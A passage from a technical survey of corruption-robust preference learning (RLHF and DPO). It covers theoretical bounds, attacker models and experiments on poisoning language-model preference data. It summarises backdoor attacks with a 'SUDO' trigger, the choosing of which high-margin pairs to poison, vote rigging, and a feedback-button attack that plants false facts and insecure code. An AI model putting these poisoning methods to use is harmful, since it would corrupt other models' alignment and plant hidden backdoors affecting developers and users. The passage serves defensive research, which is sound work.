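*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can remove the second term in the worst case. The paper studies fixed datasets with numerical rewards under strong contamination. For problems where each decision stands alone, as when a model answers a single prompt, it shows that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap below the order of $d\varepsilon$.

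Suppose 10,000 records, each with a reward of 0 or 1, cover ten styles of answer. The rarest style has at most 1,000 records. An attacker with $\varepsilon=1\%$ changes 100 of these from 0 to 1 and raises the style's average from 0.50 to 0.60, while another style has an uncorrupted average of 0.55. The learner loses 0.05 if it picks the rarest style after an attack, or if it picks the other style when there was no attack and 0.60 was the true average. With ten times as many records, the attacker could make ten times as many changes, and the two cases would be just as hard to tell apart.

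With 100 styles, the rarest has at most 100 records, and the attacker can rewrite them all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d\ge 1/\varepsilon$. This result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and never sees the records, and even if the learner chose how to distribute the data across styles. The result surprised people used to robust statistics, where the error in estimating a single mean need not grow with the dimension. Here the learner has to estimate many means, and the attacker can concentrate all its changes on one of them.

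Comparisons are vulnerable to the same attack. Reversing the goldfish preference took 46 flips per hundred labels. If pairs about rhyme make up 1% of a dataset and split the same way, flipping 0.46% of all labels is enough to reverse what a learner infers about rhyme.

Any positive guarantee therefore needs an assumption about coverage, which is how well the clean data represent the situations in which the learned policy will be judged. Coverage has several definitions in the literature. For comparisons, let $x$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, where the expectation is over the clean data.

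Uniform coverage requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to be at least some $\xi>0$, so that every direction of feature space gets its share of data. A weaker condition looks only at directions that a target policy uses. It requires a finite relative condition number,

$$\rho=\sup_w \frac{w^\top\Sigma_{\text{target}}\,w}{w^\top\Sigma\,w},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{target}}$ is the same matrix for comparisons that involve the target policy. When the actions form a plain list, as the ten styles did, $\rho$ is the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action and how often the data contain it. If a good model should answer in verse 10% of the time and verse makes up 1% of the records, $\rho$ is at least 10. If the data contain no verse, it is infinite. (A prompt with an attacker's secret trigger is in the second position, since honest records contain none.)

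Uniform coverage becomes more restrictive as the number of features grows. Mandal and colleagues need $\xi\ge5\varepsilon$ for their best bound. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to at most 4, so $\xi$ can't exceed $4/d$ and $\varepsilon$ can't exceed $0.8/d$. With ten features, that allows up to 8% corruption. But *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) suggests removing a language model's last layer and using the inputs to that layer as features, which gives thousands of them. With 4,000, the condition allows at most one corrupted record in 5,000. If the effective number of features is far smaller, as it may well be, then the data barely vary along most directions, and uniform coverage fails for that reason instead.

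### Trimming and pessimism

Mandal and colleagues' method has three stages, the first of which is a trimmed maximum likelihood fit. It fits the reward, keeps the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of records that are most probable under that fit, refits to those, and repeats until the gain falls below $\varepsilon^2$. Because the attacker may have rewritten the responses too, one version first rescales the features using a robust estimate of their spread and filters out extreme ones.

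In the goldfish example, if someone flips ten of the 73 votes for the obedient poem, an ordinary fit estimates the reward gap at 0.53 instead of about 1. A fit that trims 10% of the votes discards ten of the 37 now against the poem and estimates 0.85, which is much closer. But trimming can remove honest dissenting votes as well as false ones. On the clean votes, it removes ten of the 27 real dissenting votes and overestimates the gap at 1.46. The theorem has to allow for this error.

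When coverage is only partial, the fitted reward may be far from the truth in directions with little data. The second stage therefore collects every reward parameter θ that explains the data almost as well as the fit. For single responses, "almost" means that the average log-likelihood is lower by at most about $6\varepsilon\sqrt d$, plus a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. The third stage looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable θ in this confidence set $\Theta$:

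$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \big[V^\pi(\theta)-V^{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if θ is the true parameter, and $V^{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta)$ is that of a fixed reference policy. The reference value is subtracted because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. This approach, which researchers call pessimism, stops the learner from pursuing a high reward that depends on a few suspicious records.

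With ten features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the confidence set's allowance is 0.19. If pairs typically split 73 to 27, the true reward beats coin tossing by only 0.11 in average log-likelihood. Because this is less than the allowance, the set contains the hypothesis that all responses are equally good. Under that hypothesis no policy improves on the reference, so the reference policy is already an optimal answer. In this example, that happens once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.6%. A practitioner would presumably shrink the set, since the 6 is a constant from a proof, but the theorem wouldn't cover the result.

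The size of the final guarantee depends on coverage. The table gives the bounds for single responses, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the slope of the logistic curve. The bound in the last row also requires a finite $\rho$. It includes an extra quantity, $\nu$, which is small when the target policy's average features lie in well-covered directions.

| Coverage | Suboptimality gap | Records needed | Power of ε at 1% | At 0.1% |
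|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($\xi$) | $\frac{\sqrt d}{\xi}\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d)/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| Relative condition number ($\rho$) | $d\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}+d^{3/4}(\rho\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ | $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Generalised coverage ratio ($\nu$) | $\nu\, d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $d^4\nu^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.10 | 0.032 |

Here $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ stands for $\varepsilon\cdot e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$. This approaches linear growth slowly as ε shrinks, and at ε = 1% it is still almost nine times ε. If the bound scales with the fourth root of ε instead, a developer has to cut corruption by a factor of 16 to halve it.

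In the third column, less corruption counterintuitively calls for more data. This is because Mandal and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that $N$ is large enough for the corruption term to outweigh ordinary sampling error, and when the corruption term is smaller, it takes more data to bring sampling error below it. With ten features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the condition $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ requires a hundred billion comparisons. A developer with fewer records can give the algorithm a larger $\varepsilon$ than the true one, but with a million comparisons the condition holds only once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 46%, where the bound is useless. The missing constants could change these figures greatly in either direction, but I don't expect them to make the partial-coverage theorem applicable to a real preference dataset.

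Zhou and colleagues showed that a simpler method achieves $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ under the relative-condition-number assumption if the attacker can change only labels. They also found that the proof of the uniform-coverage bound had mistakenly dropped a factor for the flattest part of the logistic curve. That factor is about 5 when rewards differ by at most 1 and about 22 when they differ by up to 3. In the July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper, the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors. Their simulations use a grid world, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

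### Why somebody has to supply ε

Mandal and colleagues have to tell their algorithms ε, and Zhang and colleagues show that some such input is unavoidable without full coverage. (With uniform coverage, their own algorithm needs neither ε nor ξ, provided the regression routine inside it doesn't either.)

In a dataset of 10,000 records, 9,900 might concern a common style of answer with an average reward of 0.5, while the other 100 concern an unusual style and all have a reward of 1. The unusual style may really be excellent, or it may be worthless and an attacker with $\varepsilon=1\%$ may have rewritten all 100 records. The dataset is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that does well on clean data has to choose the unusual style, and it loses 0.5 per answer if the records were rewritten. The best policy in that case is the common style, which 99% of the records cover, so thin coverage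 of the best policy doesn't cause this loss.

A learner that can still collect new comparisons is better off because it can try both styles equally often. An attacker limited to 1% of the new records can then corrupt at most 2% of those about the unusual style. Labs that buy labels in weekly batches could do this in principle, but they would have to notice which conclusions rest on few records and order more comparisons for those.

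### Corruption that costs nothing

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, return to a total budget, which they write as ζ, for datasets that nobody can extend. For single decisions, it equals $\varepsilon n$ when the attacker shifts a share ε of $n$ rewards by a full unit each. Under a coverage condition that amounts to uniform coverage when rewards are linear, their bound on the suboptimality gap is

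$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\,\zeta}{n}\right),$$

and they adapt the argument of Zhang and colleagues to show that the second term can't be improved.

If ζ is of order $\sqrt n$, the second term shrinks at the same rate as the first, so the corruption does not change the order of magnitude of their sum. With ten features and a million records, the terms are 0.032 and 0.010 at $\zeta=1{,}000$, and they become equal at about 3,200. That threshold is 0.3% of the records, and the equivalent threshold for a hundred million records is 0.03%. The theorem requires ζ to be known in advance, but Ye and colleagues note that a setting based on $\sqrt n$ alone should cover any smaller amount of corruption.

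Their algorithm gives less weight to records in thinly covered directions, much like the online methods of the previous section. Unlike in those methods, each record's weight depends on the weights of all the others, so the algorithm computes them in repeated passes until they settle. It also works for nonlinear rewards, and a neural-network version roughly doubled the average score of a comparable unweighted method on simulated robot tasks with corrupted data.

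Those experiments also give a rough idea of how much milder random corruption can be than adversarial corruption. When Ye and colleagues corrupted rewards at random in a task with a running robot, a standard method with no special protection scored 7,358, slightly above their own method's 7,300. When they chose the corrupted rewards adversarially, the standard method scored −56 and theirs scored 1,017. The comparison is imprecise because the two attacks may not have changed the rewards by the same total amount.

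### Random flips and robust DPO

A constant rate of corruption does no lasting harm if the flips are random and the learner knows how frequent they are. Chowdhury and colleagues proved this for DPO. Write $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss of a record whose label favours $y_w$. Their robust version replaces it with

$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

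The correction subtracts what flipped labels contribute on average. Let $a$ be the loss with the true label and $b$ the loss with the false one. The learner sees the true label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the false one with probability ε, so the expected value of $\hat\ell$ is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=a.$$

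The terms in $b$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. On average, then, training on noisy labels minimises the loss on clean ones.

The correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to how hard each label pushes the model, even if the label is false. If the model already puts the obedient poem ahead by 1 and ε is 10%, a true label pushes with a force of 0.39 instead of 0.27, and a false one pushes the other way with a force of 0.86 instead of 0.73. With nine true labels for every false one, the average push is 0.27, the same as with clean data, whereas ordinary DPO would average only 0.17.

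With good coverage, the suboptimality gap is of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. It still goes to zero as data accumulate, but the learner needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many records as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. Ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for both the robust version and DPO on clean data.

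The result depends on the flips being spread evenly, which an attacker has no reason to do. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of all labels, all of them on prompts that contain a rule, where 46 of every hundred labels are flipped. The poem that follows the rule now wins 27% of its comparisons instead of 73%. A learner that assumes a 10% flip rate everywhere corrects this figure to $(0.27-0.1)/0.8$, or 21%, and so prefers the wrong poem more strongly than it would without the correction. On pairs the attacker left alone, the same correction raises 73% to 79%. If 95% of honest labels agree on some pair, the corrected share is 106%, and the loss keeps falling no matter how much the model widens the gap between its scores for the two responses.

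In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, choosing the value that works best on held-out records. But if those records come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same targeted flips.

Zhou and colleagues proved the general version of this point. Against an attacker who inspects the data and chooses which labels to change, robust DPO keeps an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ that no amount of data removes. They call random flipping a much weaker model and show that it is equivalent to randomised response, a privacy technique that flips each label with a chosen probability so that nobody can be sure what an annotator answered. In that case the developer knows the rate, having set it. If an attacker changes labels after the privacy noise is added, correcting for the noise magnifies those changes by a factor of $1/(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the privacy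 flip rate, or by a quarter when $p$ is 10%.

Robust DPO has nevertheless become a textbook remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the loss as a correction for noisy annotators and puts realistic flip rates between 5% and 20%. The correction is reasonable for honest mistakes if they are about equally common throughout the data. *RE-PO*, a paper on a rival method, objects that labels are not equally reliable, because annotators differ in expertise and some make little effort.

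### The theorems of 2026

Two of the most recent papers extend these guarantees to new settings but keep the same assumptions about corruption. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* considers several agents, each with its own preference label on every pair. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The algorithms still take ε as an input, and the rewards are still linear in known features. The bounds again scale as $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ with uniform coverage and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with weaker coverage, multiplied by the number of agents.

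The coverage condition is stricter than for a single agent, because the data must cover both the equilibrium and every deviation from it by one agent. The paper keeps rewards linear because the corruption measure of Ye and colleagues isn't well defined when the data contain only preferences, and because nobody seems to have a corruption-robust likelihood fit for models much richer than logistic regression. Whether partial coverage forces an error worse than linear in ε remains open.

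Ni and Lai judge their learner by its average return over the worst share $s$ of cases. Each round, the learner gets one comparison, always against the same reference. Rewards are again linear, and the learner is given the corruption budget $C$ and the link function that turns rewards into win probabilities. Focusing on the worst cases multiplies the clean part of the regret bound by $1/\sqrt s$. It multiplies the corruption part by $1/s$, because a false label about a rare bad outcome matters more. For the worst 5% of cases, those factors are about 4.5 and 20. Over a million rounds, corruption then begins to dominate the bound at about 220 flipped labels, down from about 1,000.

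## What the attacker knows and what it can change

The same 1,000 flips do more damage if the attacker can choose when to use them. Suppose a lab has ten candidate responses to the goldfish prompt, which make 45 possible pairs. In one labelling round, the lab sets a probability for each pair, draws one pair using those probabilities and shows it to an annotator, who forms an opinion and submits a label.

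An oblivious adversary fixes its plan before the first round. The plan can be specific ("the poem that breaks the rule always wins"), and the adversary may know the lab's algorithm, but it can't change the plan once the rounds begin. An adaptive adversary knows how all the earlier rounds went and can change its plan in response. A strong adversary is an adaptive one that also sees which two poems the lab has drawn before deciding what to do with the label.

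### Before or after the draw

The papers on corrupted bandits differ in which of these adversaries they defend against. Lykouris and colleagues let the adversary see the current round's uncorrupted reward for every option and the learner's probability of choosing each one, but not the option the learner then draws. Their layered algorithm has to choose at random, because a predictable choice would have probability 1 and the adversary would know it in advance.

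Agarwal and colleagues' adversary sees all 45 outcomes and may reverse any of them, but it must act before the learner chooses a pair, so it does not know which comparison will be used. Di and colleagues consider that order of events unrealistic, and their adversary acts after seeing the chosen pair and the true label.

How much of its budget an attacker uses depends heavily on whether it acts before or after the lab draws a pair. Suppose the obedient poem beats each of the other nine 73% of the time, the lab draws pairs with equal probability, and an attacker wants the poem to lose every comparison for 1,000 rounds. Under the rules of Agarwal and colleagues, the attacker acts before the draw, so it must make the poem lose all nine of its possible comparisons in every round, which takes about 6,570 reversals. A strong attacker acts after the draw and flips only the 146 or so labels that favour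 the poem in the roughly 200 rounds where it appears. The learner receives the same kind of data either way, but acting before the draw uses 45 times as much of the budget.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves a general gap of this kind for ordinary bandits with $K$ options. If the learner knows the budget $C$, corruption adds regret of order $C$ when the adversary acts before the draw and of order $KC$ when it acts afterwards. An adversary that acts after the draw can make the best option look bad each time the learner tries it, until the learner rarely does. Against some algorithms this takes a budget of only order $\log T$, while an adversary that acts first would have to corrupt the best option in all $T$ rounds. Choosing at random does not protect the learner from an attacker that sees the choice, but widening the confidence intervals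 does if the learner knows $C$.

An attacker can succeed without knowing people's true preferences. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on RUCB, a widely used dueling algorithm. The attacker has a favourite option and changes only the comparisons that include it, replacing each result with a biased coin toss that the favourite usually wins. After on the order of $K\ln T$ flipped labels, where $K$ is the number of options and $T$ the number of rounds, the learner picks the favourite in nearly all remaining rounds. With ten options, a million rounds and a coin that raises the favourite's win rate from 27% to 75%, the bound is about 2,600 flipped labels, or 0.26% of the total. This assumes typical settings and a hidden constant of 1.

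An annotator reads both responses before choosing between them, so the strong model is the one that fits labelling work. Some voters have even more information. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) studies a public website where visitors compare anonymous language models. A dishonest visitor can write a prompt, guess from the replies which models wrote them, and vote for the model they want to promote.

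Guarantees that rely on hiding the draw from the attacker, including those of Lykouris and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, therefore don't cover a dishonest annotator. The guarantee of Di and colleagues covers even a dishonest annotator who knows the true reward function and everyone else's labels, which is more than any real annotator knows.

### Reading the dataset first

When the dataset is fixed, the learner draws no samples, so the main distinction is whether the attacker reads the records before altering them. Strong contamination, from the previous section, describes an adaptive attacker, who does read them first. An oblivious attacker chooses a rule before seeing any records. The rule alters a share ε of them on average, and the dataset is drawn from the altered source.

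An oblivious attack can still target particular records. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, 50 of them about rhyme, an attacker with ε = 1% could read the dataset and rewrite all 50. An oblivious attacker can do the same with the rule "replace every record about rhyme". The Huber attacker in that example was weaker because it could only add records, not because it was oblivious.

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) asked whether reading the data ever helps an attacker. It can help against a badly designed algorithm. Suppose a lab approves a model only if the number of votes for it is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can count the votes needs to change at most 50 of them to get approval, but one who can't count them has hardly any influence over the outcome.

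Blanc and colleagues proved that reading the data gives an attacker no real advantage against algorithms that use only averages over the data. They proved the same for attackers that can only add records, provided the lab collects more records than it needs and, after the attack, runs its algorithm on a random subset. In the voting example, the random selection prevents the attacker from knowing which votes will count.

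They conjectured that this precaution, called subsampling, works for every kind of corruption. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it, in work that they first posted in 2024 and revised in October 2026. If the original algorithm uses $n$ records, the lab has to collect

$$m=O\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\gamma^4}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of versions of a record that the attacker can choose from, including the original. The two kinds of attacker can then achieve the same results, up to a difference of $\gamma$ in the probability of any outcome.

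The proof has to deal with adaptive attacks that no single rule fixed in advance can imitate. Suppose people are evenly split between two poems and the attacker may change half the labels. After reading the labels, it can flip those in the minority to make them unanimous, so each poem gets every label in half of all such datasets. An oblivious attacker can match this by tossing a coin beforehand to choose which poem to favor. Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to a random mixture of oblivious ones. At least one attack in the mixture must do as well as their average, so an algorithm that withstands every oblivious attack also withstands the adaptive one.

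For flipped labels, $d$ is 2, however long or varied the responses are. But the factor $n^4$ makes the required dataset very large. If the hidden constant is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, a lab whose algorithm needs 100 labels would have to collect about half a trillion, and a million labels would be enough for a subset of only four.

Some tasks do need more data. One example, from Blanc and Valiant, is estimating the size of a set from random draws, where the required sample size is roughly squared if the attacker can read the draws before deleting some. For deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample, however, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that similar sample sizes are enough against both attackers, after a slight adjustment to ε. The general theorem doesn't show where preference learning falls between these cases.

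An attacker that can rewrite responses has far more versions to choose from. For responses of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln d$ is about 2,160, and the formula requires about ten million times as many records as it does for flips. If there are infinitely many possible records, the equivalence can fail altogether. Lechner, Bie and Kamath construct an example in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025). A learner can solve their problem, which they call somewhat contrived, if an oblivious attacker adds records but not if an adaptive one does. Responses in preference data have a maximum length, so the number of possible records is finite.

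Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness, so in principle a developer loses little by assuming that the attacker has read all of it.

### When earlier labels shape later data

The equivalence assumes that the records come independently from one source. This assumption fails in a bandit problem, where past labels determine which comparisons the learner makes next. It also fails at a lab that retrains its model between deliveries, because the retrained model writes the next responses. Blanc and colleagues call adaptivity in such online settings a "notably different notion".

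The gap Wang and colleagues proved means the equivalence can't simply carry over to strong adversaries. Subsampling doesn't help against them because a random subset contains, on average, the same share of false labels about each option as the full data. If a learner tests an option only 100 times and the attacker falsifies all 100 results, every subset of those results is false too. With a fixed dataset, the attacker can't change the number of records about an option, but in sequential learning, its early flips make the learner test the option less often, so the attacker has fewer results to falsify later.

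Random sampling becomes unreliable if the attacker can watch it. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) studies a sampler that keeps some items from a stream while an adversary chooses what comes next. Suppose the items are numbers, and the adversary makes all later numbers larger than the current one if the sampler keeps it, and smaller if the sampler discards it. Every kept number is then smaller than every discarded one, so the sample misrepresents the stream. The paper proves that a sample of fixed size can remain representative only for families of questions with a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard a family is to learn online.

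Weekly deliveries of labels fall between the two settings. If the lab fixes a batch's prompts and responses before labelling begins, an attacker working on that batch resembles one attacking a fixed dataset, and the equivalence may apply within the batch, but it doesn't apply across batches. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates how much damage an attacker could do to a particular learner by adapting during training. One of its tests uses HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings, but the reward model in that test is linear and uses features from an older language model.

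### From a false label to a false record

A crowd annotator who receives finished pairs controls only the label, as in the model of Di and colleagues. Some insiders also control only the label, though they can read much more than an annotator can. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the operator of a training platform searches a customer's dataset for records on a chosen topic and swaps their preferred and rejected responses.

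*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows what such an insider can do with the whole dataset. In the earlier goldfish example, flipping a true label turned a push of 0.27 into a push of 0.73 in the opposite direction. The total change is 1, whatever gap the model currently has. For DPO with policies that are linear in known features (before normalisation), each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, equal in size to $\beta$ times the feature difference between the two responses.

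An attacker with the dataset can therefore work out in advance which flips add up to the model it wants. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at that model, and feature vectors have length at most 1, the attack needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and there may be no set that works, because the attacker can use only comparisons that are already in the dataset. For neural networks the shift also changes as training proceeds. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the same restricted attacker and uses convex programming to make existing attacks cheaper.

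A dataset publisher can add comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this attack on RLHF and DPO under similar linearity assumptions. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper's theory implies that the attacker must add records in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Contributors can also do harm with records whose labels are all correct. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which attacks image generators, the attacker submits pairs of images and honest annotators choose between them. The attacker alters the better image in a pair so that the image encoder represents it like a picture containing an unwanted concept. Annotators can't see the concept in the altered image, so they still prefer it. The reward model then learns to favour the concept. The attacker in *DPOison-VL* (2026) contributes correctly labelled pairs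 to the training of a model that answers questions about images, and has full access to the initial model.

These attacks involve no flips, so $C$ is 0, and the theorem of Di and colleagues would guarantee the same performance as on clean data if the true reward depended only on the features. That condition fails here because two images that people would judge differently have nearly the same features. Text probably offers less room for changes that people can't see, so the attacks may not transfer easily to chatbots.

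### A user who votes on responses it has elicited

People who use a chatbot can't directly write the responses it trains on, but they can write prompts and press a feedback button. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal when training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user could exploit this. The user asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that a wag is not a recognised species. The user upvotes the false reply whenever the model gives it. The prompt uses a coin flip because a user can't reward a reply that the model never gives, and rewarding one that it always gives teaches it little. A second version of the prompt ends with "What is a Wag?", so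 that training ties the false reply to a question other users might ask.

GPT-5 gave the false reply in 43% of trials, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it in 47% and 68%. Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr on 2,000 records, of which 200 simulated the attacker's votes and the rest came from a public preference dataset. They mainly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from votes on single responses rather than comparisons between pairs.

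Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement about wags in 5% of two-option questions. After training, the rate was 51% with the plain coin prompt and 65% with the question added. With fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and it was still 73% with 100 ordinary records for each malicious one. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

However, these results are weaker than they look. A model can score 51% on two-option questions by guessing, so the plain prompt may only have made Zephyr unsure. The false claims about wags and the news didn't appear in answers to open questions, even with 5,000 records, 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them malicious, they appeared in 16% of answers. With DPO, the measured effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it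 is much smaller.

The exception was insecure code, where the attacker rewarded programs that skip a check on a website's security certificate. When 200 of the 2,000 records were malicious, 60% of Zephyr's freely written solutions skipped the check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. Commercial developers may filter votes in ways that this experiment didn't test.

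Any theorem that measures corruption by counting flipped labels fits this attack poorly. The attacker does harm through its choice of prompt, and some of its votes may not be false. Both replies obey the coin prompt, so an honest voter might have no reason to prefer either.

### Which powers the theorems cover

The table compares four kinds of attacker with the theorems that allow them at least as much power.

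| Attacker | What it sees first | What it controls | Theorems that allow this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd annotator | The prompt and both responses | The label | Di and colleagues |
| User with a feedback button | Its own prompt and the model's response | The prompt and the vote | Mandal and colleagues, if the votes form pairs |
| Dataset contributor or publisher | Its own records, perhaps all of them | Prompts, responses and labels | Mandal and colleagues |
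| Insider | The whole dataset | Any label, perhaps any record | Zhou and colleagues for labels, Mandal and colleagues for records |

The strong model for sequential learning and strong contamination for fixed datasets both allow the attacker at least as much knowledge as any attacker in the table has. Strong contamination also covers added records. For example, adding 1,000 records to 99,000 honest ones produces a dataset of 100,000 with ε = 1%.

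An attacker's control over content is harder to model, even for Mandal and colleagues, who let the attacker rewrite everything in a record. Their bounds depend on honest records that cover the same kinds of prompts and responses as the false ones. An attacker who writes prompts can choose ones that no honest record covers, as Hillel and colleagues did with the coin prompt and Rando and Tramèr did with their trigger word. These theorems don't apply to an attacker who can also tamper with earlier training stages, because they take the reference model and the features as given.

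## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The theorems' first premise is that corruption is small and has a known limit. A limit rules out an attack only if it is lower than the amount of corruption the attack needs. Keeping corruption under 5%, for example, would rule out an attack that needs a tenth of the dataset. In experiments, attacks have needed anywhere from about 50 examples to a quarter of the data, and much of that variation comes from what the attacker wants the model to do.

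### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr simulated their malicious annotator using 42,537 comparisons in which people had picked the more harmless of two responses. They appended the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the labels in a random share of these comparisons, then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the resulting data.

Poisoning 0.5% of the records, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On test prompts with the trigger, the model scored the safer response higher in 44% of pairs, down from about 75%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, so the model now scored the harmful response higher more often than not. Poisoning 4% of the records lowered the share to about 30%, and going above 5% had little further effect. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy did not change even at 10% poison, so an ordinary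 test would not reveal the attack.

The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train language models against the poisoned reward models, then compared their responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned, and it grew stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

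The reason is probably that the language model writes its own responses during PPO. A poisoned reward model gives harmful answers to triggered prompts a high score, but this has no effect until the language model happens to write one. Extra poison helps the attack by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into the PPO stage. The second effect depends on Rando and Tramèr's assumption that the lab reuses its labelling prompts for PPO, as the dataset's creators did. A lab that took its PPO prompts from somewhere else would presumably be harder to attack.

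An attacker with a narrower goal needs fewer poisoned examples. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough, but the backdoor rarely worked on other harmful topics.

They also found a hint that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. At 3% poison, one pass of PPO over the data did not produce the general backdoor. Two passes did, but the backdoor was weaker than after one pass at 5%, even though the model had processed more triggered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). This evidence is thin because the second pass repeated the same triggered prompts and also doubled the number of clean prompts processed. Every experiment also used the same dataset, so "5%" and "2,100 comparisons" describe the same result.

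### Choosing which pairs to poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on the same 42,537 comparisons with three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose records at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of them, about as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed with PPO, even though DPO might seem easier to poison because it has no separate reward model.

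They brought this down to 0.5% by choosing which records to poison. They trained a model on clean data, calculated how strongly it favoured the chosen response in each pair, and poisoned the pairs with the largest margins. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the final model's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 212 selected records, 2.26 with 212 random ones, and 3.43 with about 1,700 random ones. After only two passes, selecting the 212 records made hardly any difference (2.09 with selected records, 1.99 with random ones).

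Few annotators could do this, since the attacker needs the clean dataset and either the developer's model or a closely related one. The most influential records differ from model to model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An insider or the publisher of a dataset that many developers use with the same open model might manage it. Selecting records by their reward margin didn't give attacks on PPO the same advantage.

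An attack without a trigger needs far more poisoned examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral 7B more harmful on every prompt by flipping labels without changing the prompts. Even when they carefully selected which labels to flip, they had to flip about 25% of them, which had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Random flips at that rate erase all the information in the labels, so an attacker without a trigger has to erase much of the information in the clean data.

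*PoisonBench* (2024) tests 22 models in eight scenarios and poisons only the preference data, leaving the supervised fine-tuning data clean. Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. The paper reports a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the attack's effect (a straight line on a logarithmic scale), so a developer can't count on a threshold below which poison does nothing. Backdoors also sometimes responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

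### Learning a preference without acting on it

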